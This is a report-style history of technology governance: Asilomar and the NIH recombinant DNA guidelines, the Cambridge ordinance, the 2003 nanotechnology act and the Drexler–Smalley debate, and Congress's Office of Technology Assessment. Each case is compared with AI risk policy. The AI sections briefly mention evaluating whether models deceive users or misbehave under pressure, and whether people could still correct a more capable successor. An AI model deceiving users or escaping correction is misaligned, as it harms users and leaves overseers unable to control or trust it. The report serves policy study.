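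The discussion was bad-tempered. One working group presented a long classification of experiments, with precautions for each. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. Brenner also promoted biological containment, which became the conference's most useful idea. Besides sealing the laboratory, scientists would use bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside it. Both those who wanted to resume work and those who wanted precautions could support this.

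On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment hurt someone, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. By several accounts this frightened the audience into agreeing. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning the conference approved it with only four or five votes against. Watson voted no, as did Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator at Stanford, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing the final wording.

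The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. Precautions would start strict and change as knowledge improved. The statement sorted experiments into four grades of risk, from minimal to high, and deferred some, including the copying of DNA from highly dangerous germs and of genes for toxins.

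### How the guidelines worked

By then the NIH had created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which the Berg letter had asked for. The committee first met the day after the conference ended and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, who later wrote the history cited above, released the full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

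The guidelines gave each type of experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The descriptions below come from the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory kept at negative air pressure |
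| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

If a billion EK2 bacteria escaped, about ten should survive. The two scales were used together, and the Asilomar statement had allowed that an organism proven to be weaker might justify a less elaborate building. Scientists who wanted to avoid the cost of a high-containment laboratory therefore had a reason to develop safer bacteria.

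The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them more easily. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency that funded most of the research should not also police it.

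Private firms took no NIH money, so the guidelines did not bind them. Sources disagree about why firms followed them anyway. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies, which used their existing powers over the few private laboratories then doing such work. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes compliance as voluntary and adds that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety.

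By this report's measures, the scientists had won capacity inside government (the RAC) and rules that the NIH could enforce on the laboratories it funded, but there was no law that covered everyone.

### Cambridge holds a hearing

The first such law came from the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and said that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations.

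Scientists who answered in probabilities did badly when councillors asked for zero risk. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people also took the scientists' earlier willingness to accept limits as an admission of guilt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that at a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended it by three months.

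The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained the choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and most people who understood the subject would already have a settled view. He also rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. Sullivan instead picked residents who had never done biological research, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse, a doctor and a nun who worked at a local hospital. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

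In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it, and banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and any experiment for which the NIH later relaxed its rules needed the committee's approval.

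Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and some of the people involved credit the ordinance. In *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of the drug company Biogen, told GBH News that settled rules had removed a lot of uncertainty. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance probably deserves only part of the credit, but it clearly did not drive the industry away. The board also showed that people without scientific training could reach a workable decision on a technical dispute, given months to work and the chance to question both sides.

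### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest bill, which would have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. More ambitious bills soon overtook it. A House subcommittee held twelve days of hearings between March and September 1977, recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

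None of the bills became law. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions among members, some of whom wanted strong legislation with penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Berg instead told Grace in an interview that members lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology could make money. The case for a law also weakened in 1977, when specialists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. And since the NIH guidelines already covered most laboratories, legislators could reject a bill without leaving the research uncontrolled.

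The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. The revised version, which took effect in January 1979, eased the requirements for *E. coli* experiments, none of which had caused harm, and gave much of the enforcement to researchers' own institutions. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had added members of the public to the RAC. Fredrickson feared that they would not understand the science, but later decided that they had helped to calm the politics. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of high-school courses.

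### Should scientists write their own rules?

MIRI published Grace's study to check whether Asilomar was as successful as people remember. Grace, who interviewed Berg and Baltimore, found that the participants achieved most of what they set out to do. The pause held, the conference produced recommendations, and the NIH adopted rules and later loosened them as planned. But the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a real one. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria, which proved hardier than their designers believed.

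Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and that better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Rules that start strict and loosen with experience suit the first kind of danger far better, because they depend on people surviving the early mistakes.

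Supporters of the scientists' approach credit their openness. Berg believed that they earned public trust by raising the alarm about their own work and letting reporters watch, and that they would have lost that trust if someone else had exposed the problem. The reaction in Cambridge shows that openness also had drawbacks. The stronger argument for the scientists is that they brought a specific proposal that officials could put into effect the next day and change later.

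Critics object first to who set the agenda. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter whose signatories included molecular biologists. It said that their profession could not regulate the field wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg defended the agenda by saying that the scientists had no control over germ warfare and that wider ethical questions would have swamped the immediate one. His defence has some force on weapons, since governments had already negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. But his defence does not explain why the conference dealt so little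 with commercial uses, which were only a few years away.

The scientists also had a stake in how the risks were judged. Pollack and Berg both noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Grace notes that many scientists also wanted to avoid outside regulation, which could have led them to appear more in control of the risks than they were. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspected that the organisers refused to publish one group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might invite outside control. Some scientists felt pressure in the opposite direction. Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and Cohen complained that people who doubted the dangers were afraid to say so.

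Given what biologists had learned by 1979, a strict federal law would probably have outlasted its usefulness. But the scientists' claim that only voluntary guidelines could keep up with the research looks weak, because the Cambridge ordinance bound private firms and still incorporated the NIH's amendments as they were made. Self-regulation worked tolerably well here for a danger that proved small. If the experiments had looked really dangerous, the same scientists would have had to close down much of their own field, and Grace doubts that they would have done so without strong evidence.

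### Asilomar again, and the comparison with AI

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar", a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They discussed the overlap of AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, and the release of engineered organisms. Participants wrote "entreaties", short calls for action or discussion, rather than one set of rules. Each entreaty needed the support of at least a tenth of attendees (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, contributed to several on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology and on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules (MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*).

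Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of biotechnology, noted that the meeting produced no joint statement. One participant, writing for NC State, reported that there was no consensus. The format did not require one, and the range of subjects would have made it difficult to reach. During the conference, civil society groups issued a statement arguing that scientists must not regulate themselves and that some of the technologies posed "existential threats" (GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

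Grace's study compared Asilomar with work on AI risk as it stood in 2015. Both involved new dangers that were hard to assess and too serious to learn about by trial and error. Grace saw two main differences. Eminent biologists led the effort on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could do that year, while the work on AI risk concerned something fifteen or more years away. The first difference has shrunk a good deal since then, as leading AI researchers were among those who signed the 2023 extinction statement.

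Other differences affect whether anyone could repeat what the biologists did. The NIH could set conditions for almost every American laboratory through its grants. Companies pay for most frontier AI development themselves, so public funders can't use grant conditions to back agreements such as the AI companies' voluntary accord of 2026. The leading molecular biologists also fitted into one conference centre and mostly knew each other. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger, competition is fiercer and more money is at stake. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive, but in AI those interests are already present.

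## Molecular nanotechnology: how an early warning lost its hearing, 1986–2006

K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, feared machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had feared experiments they could have started the following week. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted that people would one day make almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time, and that the same ability could destroy life on Earth. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology, a word Drexler had made popular, and dropped a planned study of whether his machines could work.

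### Machines that build with molecules

Chemists usually mix substances in a liquid and rely on heat to move the molecules around until they meet. Drexler proposed a tiny device, the assembler, that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that it bonded only there. Cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in the order a gene specifies. Drexler thought engineers could build machines that used tougher materials and made a much wider range of products. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) lists the benefits Drexler foresaw, including manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system.

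One assembler could make very little, so a useful factory would need billions, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of raw material, though in a bottle of chemicals they soon would. The danger was a machine that could feed on the natural world, as bacteria do, and spread faster than anything living could resist. Drexler called this outcome "grey goo". He also warned that a state with assemblers could build a huge arsenal very quickly, but far fewer people remember that warning.

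Drexler expected somebody to develop assemblers eventually, so he called for society to prepare rather than for a ban. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to help society prepare.

### From a Senate hearing to a national programme

According to the reference article *Kim Eric Drexler*, Drexler testified in June 1992 to the Senate's subcommittee on science, technology and space, chaired by Al Gore. The hearing was about technologies for a sustainable world, and it brought Drexler attention but little else. Ten years later, Senator Ron Wyden described another hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Nanotechnology* (2005), as the Senate's first on the subject. Either Wyden did not know about Drexler's testimony or "nanotechnology" no longer meant what Drexler had talked about.

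The meaning of "nanotechnology" had changed by then. In the late 1990s two White House officials, Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil, set out to win more money for research on very small structures. They recall promising to fight for any increases that science agencies requested, and choosing goals the public could grasp, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. The result was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Bill Clinton announced in 2000. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described its subject as materials, devices and systems with new properties, made by controlling matter at a scale of up to tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre). This covered sunscreens and computer chips as well as assemblers, so many chemists and physicists could apply for the money. Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish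 it from this broader field.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy took self-replicating machines seriously and concluded that scientists should give up some lines of research. Drexler concluded instead that the United States and its allies had to develop the technology first. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that kill people, followed in 2002. The word "nanotechnology" now referred both to the new federal programme's field and to a popular story about the end of the world. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University and one of the programme's leading advocates, urged people not to let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from the field.

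### How Congress narrowed the study

Drexler's supporters did well at first in the House of Representatives. Peterson testified to its science committee on 9 April 2003. Three weeks later the committee added two studies to its nanotechnology bill, both by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). David Wu proposed one on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Brad Sherman proposed one on safety standards. The full House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes the preceding debate as centred on the technology's possible effects on society.

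The Senate's bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), contained neither study. Members of both chambers agreed on a compromise in November, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December as the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003).

| | House bill, May 2003 | Senate committee's bill | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing: state of the technology, barriers, current research, likely date, research agenda | None | Molecular self-assembly, with no list of questions |
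| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release, who gets molecular manufacturing, and other topics | None | Much the same list, without the distribution of molecular manufacturing |
| Advanced AI | Programme to address "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | Not mentioned | Programme to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

The key sentence changed by only a few words. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) called for a study of the feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". The final text changed this to "molecular self-assembly for the manufacture" of the same things. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to position them, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble. Chemists already knew it worked.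 An industry newsletter, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, compared the new study with an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Tim Kyger, Foresight's own representative in Washington, missed the difference at first and told a reporter he was pleased that the study had survived (Nanobot's *Senate passes compromise nano bill* (2003)).

The act therefore still ordered a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, but not a study of whether anyone could build them. Saving money cannot have been the reason for leaving out the second study, because the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that all the outside advice and studies in the House bill would cost about $700,000 a year.

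A trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had lobbied against the study. Its vice-president, Nathan Tinker, told a reporter that Alliance leaders had called the House's text troublesome in a meeting with Senator John McCain's staff, and had asked the government to concentrate on products that would have a market within about fifteen years. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collected this account and the angry reactions. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the Alliance, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". This does not prove that the lobbying caused the change, since the Senate had never wanted the study and the two chambers had to agree on a text. But a plain compromise would have shortened or dropped the House's questions, whereas the negotiators replaced them with one whose answer chemists already knew.

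### Drexler against Smalley

Two days before Bush signed the act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Smalley on whether assemblers were physically possible. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

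Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Smalley answered that using larger building blocks would make the problem worse, because each has more atoms to control.

Smalley then responded to the comparison with enzymes. He argued that an assembler using enzymes would need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

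Drexler said that his factories would be fixed, desktop-sized plants in which computers controlled conveyors and positioning arms, with no enzymes or roaming robots. Holding molecules in exact positions would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a particular reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

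Drexler was right that Smalley's argument about fingers did not apply to his design, but Smalley's last objection was much better. He asked which reactions would work, and Drexler could offer only theory and computer modelling in reply. A sympathetic 2004 essay by Adam Keiper in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, concluded that the two men had talked past each other. Drexler twice asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, but Smalley never responded. Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children", after reading school essays in which nearly half of the pupils assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.

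### The retreat from grey goo, and two verdicts

By the following summer Drexler no longer treated grey goo as the main danger. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A factory could make parts for more factories while depending entirely on outside instructions and specially prepared materials, so it could not escape and feed on the environment. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Drexler and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle, but that building one would be hard and would not happen by accident. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious matters such as competition between states.

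In Britain, grey goo reached the newspapers in 2003 through remarks by Prince Charles. That year the government asked the Royal Society (the national science academy) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many experts at one of the study's workshops thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible. They worried more that nanoparticles might harm people or wildlife in unexpected ways. The final report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, which would require safety tests and labels (The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004)). It also advised against releasing free nanoparticles into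 the environment until scientists knew more.

The American committee that carried out the narrowed study held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to split its task in two. One part dealt with self-assembly. The other dealt with manufacturing by chemical reactions at chosen sites, which was essentially Drexler's idea, so the committee restored much of what Congress had removed. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but not yet demonstrated for complex ones. Twenty years after Drexler's book, the committee said that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiency the systems he proposed would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory by experiment. The committee treated Drexler's proposal much more favorably than Smalley had, and the Foresight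 Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the report as good news.

### Why the warning lost credibility

Drexler lost his hearing in Congress partly because he could not name a cheap experiment to show whether he was right. Many chemists would say that he was wrong, or at least far too early, and they have a strong case on timing because nobody has built an assembler since. But being early does not fully explain the loss, since the House had backed a feasibility study precisely because its members did not know the answer. The lack of a test was a deeper problem. Frisch and Peierls had got their figures badly wrong too, but they had named a small test that would expose the mistake, whereas Drexler's theory needed years of engineering before anyone could say that it had failed. He also weakened his position by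 writing in an open letter to the president that policymakers "need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts", when officials who cannot check the chemistry themselves have few other people to ask.

The funders' interest in keeping their distance explains the events of 2003 better. Researchers and companies wanted the excitement that Drexler's word had created without the fear attached to it. Keiper argued that politicians had paid for nanotechnology because they believed in Drexler's version, and quoted a congressman, Michael Burgess, looking forward to "an age of self-replication". If so, the Alliance had good reason to avoid an official study. Finding that assemblers were possible would have revived the fears, and finding that they were impossible might have cooled the enthusiasm. But commercial interest does not explain everything, since the British experts also dismissed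 self-replicating robots and still recommended tighter rules for the industry. Drexler had an interest too, because he led an institute that promoted the technology he warned about.

Drexler thought that one frightening scenario, grey goo, had crowded out everything else. It certainly gave his opponents an easy target, because they could refute grey goo and appear to have refuted molecular manufacturing as a whole. It also hid his argument about an arms race, which did not depend on an accident. But this vivid and probably mistaken fear also helped get the British government to look at the ordinary risks. The study it requested followed the grey goo headlines by weeks and produced the most practical advice of the whole episode, on nanoparticles, which were a more immediate concern.

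The weakness of the evidence therefore seems to have done the most damage, because it left the warning with no defence against the other two pressures. With an experiment to point to, Drexler could have answered Smalley, and the Alliance would have found the feasibility study harder to dismiss. Drexler won attention, and the word he popularised helped to create a large research programme. But the programme did not set out to study his warning, and no government made a binding rule about assemblers.

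### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who warned about superintelligence before about 2020 were in much the same position as Drexler. They described a machine that did not exist, reasoned from theory, and relied on a scenario that was easy to mock. Some also hoped to build the machine they feared. Advocates still risk being dismissed because of one lurid scenario, and they still disagree about whether to open with extinction when they brief legislators.

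AI differs from molecular nanotechnology in that claims about it can be tested. When Smalley called assemblers impossible, nobody could produce one to prove him wrong. Capable AI systems already exist, and governments can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An official who doubts that a model can deceive its users or help with a cyberattack can ask for a demonstration. Leading AI researchers have also endorsed the warning about AI by signing the 2023 extinction statement, whereas the most eminent scientist in the nanotechnology dispute was on the sceptical side.

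Evaluations can show that a current model has a dangerous skill or behaves badly under pressure, but they cannot show what a much more capable successor would do, or whether people could still correct it. Advocates still have to extrapolate there, as Drexler did. They can at least avoid his difficulty over experiments by saying in advance which test results would make them more or less worried.

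## Technical advice inside the US Congress, 1972–2026

From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies at legislators' request. Congress then closed it, so when members argued over Drexler's assemblers in 2003, they had no technical office of their own to ask whether such machines could work. A team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now does part of OTA's work. Outside organisations also pay scientists and engineers to work in legislators' offices for a year or two. A legislator assessing the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction has only this help, if any.

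### An office that gave options

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 mainly because it distrusted the president's experts. Legislators were arguing with the White House about supersonic airliners, missile defence and energy, and the officials who wanted money for a project usually supplied the expert testimony in its favour. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Charles Mosher, a Republican, who told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

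A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, controlled the office and appointed its director. The chair alternated between the two chambers. Despite this balance, board members at first placed their own aides on OTA's staff, and in 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, the second director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage. When a senator threatened to halve the budget over it, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation.

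A study normally began with a request from a committee chair, and OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree. OTA's staff often suggested the topic. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the steps that followed. Once the board had approved the project, a small team of analysts ran it and hired contractors for parts of the research. A panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, including people from industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 other reviewers might read the draft, and the team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and then the board had to approve the final text. A study took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

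The finished report set out several policies that Congress could adopt, with the case for and against each, and recommended none of them. This annoyed some readers, including a leading congressman who complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed clear strategic advice. But a board split evenly between the parties would have struggled to approve any contentious recommendation, and many legislators did not want one. OTA could also leave its experts' disagreements in the report, whereas the National Academies' panels of eminent scientists, which also advise Congress, usually have to reach a consensus and tell the government what to do.

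OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. During OTA's last decade, the law capped its permanent staff at 143, though temporary workers and contractors brought the total to around 200. About 2,000 outside experts contributed each year. OTA issued some 750 publications, from book-length assessments to short background papers.

Some reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a traceable effect. In 1983 a committee asked OTA whether lie detectors worked. OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using the machines to screen employees. In 1988 Congress placed strict limits on employers' use of them. More often OTA helped a committee frame a question, or persuaded it to drop a bill, and few people outside the committee would have noticed.

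### Three reports on missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as "Star Wars", to shield the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could stop the missiles. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked OTA to publish Carter's findings before a hearing in April 1984.

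Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely for the public to expect or the government to base policy on. The Pentagon listed what it considered errors and formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper. John Gibbons, OTA's director since 1979, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, including William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, and Glenn Kent, a retired air force general. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it. Warner dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defence.

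Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger. Carter's work was a background paper, so it had no advisory panel and did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 above which the board had to approve spending. Warner also reports that an army official warned OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and that OTA published it without asking those offices to clear it. Newspapers and campaigners then treated one contractor's analysis as the official view of Congress's experts.

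However, OTA came to much the same conclusion when it followed its full procedure. The board had already ordered a proper assessment, which appeared in 1985. It found that defences might save "a substantial fraction" of American missiles from a first strike but offered little hope of protecting cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. Congress ordered a third study by law and, according to OTA's introduction to it, specifically asked whether anyone could write the software. In the classified version, which was finished in 1988 and ran to about 900 pages, OTA warned that the system might "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* took its title from that warning.

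Nobody has built the shield that Reagan described. This does not prove that it was impossible, since Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for cutting the programme, but the technical judgement has held up well. OTA still lost friends over it. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". At a board meeting in March 1984, before Carter's paper appeared, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice-chairman, warned that by taking on such partisan questions Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

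### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. The House leadership's budget bill for 1996 gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) nothing. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed keeping it inside the Congressional Research Service, Congress's reference service, with $15 million a year instead of $22 million. The House first rejected the money 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House then approved the money 220 to 204 (AIP, *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote*, 1995). In July 1995 the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar proposal. The final bill funded only an orderly shutdown, and OTA closed on 29 September.

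The official reason for abolishing OTA was cost, but the sum was tiny. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have paid for OTA in full and still met its target. Republicans were about to ask other people to accept cuts, and abolishing one of Congress's own agencies let the leadership show that they were serious. Fazio later called OTA "a symbolically important entity to get rid of" (in The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*).

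Another explanation is revenge for the missile-defence reports. The journalist Chris Mooney, interviewed in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Junking Science* (2005), called them OTA's "main sin" in Republican eyes. The resentment was certainly real, and few Republicans would have admitted to it in a budget debate. But Orrin Hatch, who had asked the Senate's ethics committee to investigate the Carter paper in 1984, helped sponsor the Senate attempt to save OTA. So did Stevens, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) records. Both men were already on OTA's board at the time of the Carter paper and knew the office's other work. Anger over missile defence probably counted for more among Republicans who knew little else about OTA.

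Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Studies took 18 to 24 months, and some did arrive too late. Former staff replied that most subjects were slow-moving, "termites in the basement" and not a "wolf at the door". But slowness cannot have been decisive, because the House committee that cut OTA's funding named the National Academies as a possible substitute, and their reports often took longer. The claim that other offices duplicated OTA's work is also weak. The head of the GAO told the Los Angeles Times that his agency, which was losing staff itself, lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports (Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995)).

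The best explanation for why Congress closed OTA in particular is that hardly anyone would miss it. It worked for committee chairs, and the large group of new members barely knew it existed. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributes the closure to OTA's neutrality, which left it with few enemies but no loyal supporters, and suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely in 1995, because the obvious supporters were Democrats, who had just lost both chambers. OTA might have done better by helping junior members with small requests, as the Congressional Research Service does every day.

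OTA was an example of capacity, the third of the four results used to describe the other cases. It lasted two decades, until Congress cut its funding in a single budget cycle.

### What the GAO took over

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could bring OTA back by funding it. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican physicist who wanted OTA back, said there was "zero chance" of restoring the old office while his party controlled Congress (Washington Monthly, *Science and Politics*, 2003). In 2004 Rush Holt, a Democratic physicist, asked the House for $30 million to build a similar centre at the GAO, and lost by 252 votes to 115. The House approved $6 million for OTA itself in 2019, but the final law did not include the money.

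The GAO had meanwhile begun doing technology assessments on a much smaller scale. In 2002 Congress had it spend up to $500,000 on a trial study of the use of fingerprints and other biometric checks at borders. The GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than OTA had completed in a typical year. In January 2019, at Congress's urging, it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It planned to expand the team from 49 staff to 70 within the year and eventually to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff.

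GAO's new team has other duties, including auditing federal science programmes and advising on the cost of large engineering projects. GAO is used to reviewing how officials spent money, whereas OTA's job was to look ahead. The team also has no board of legislators to argue over its topics. But it is part of an agency that Congress uses constantly and would find hard to abolish. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body, reviewed how Congress gets technical advice. It recommended strengthening the GAO team and adding a small office to help committees recruit scientific advisers. Its panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, and one member said it was hard to ignore that Congress had declined to do so for 25 years.

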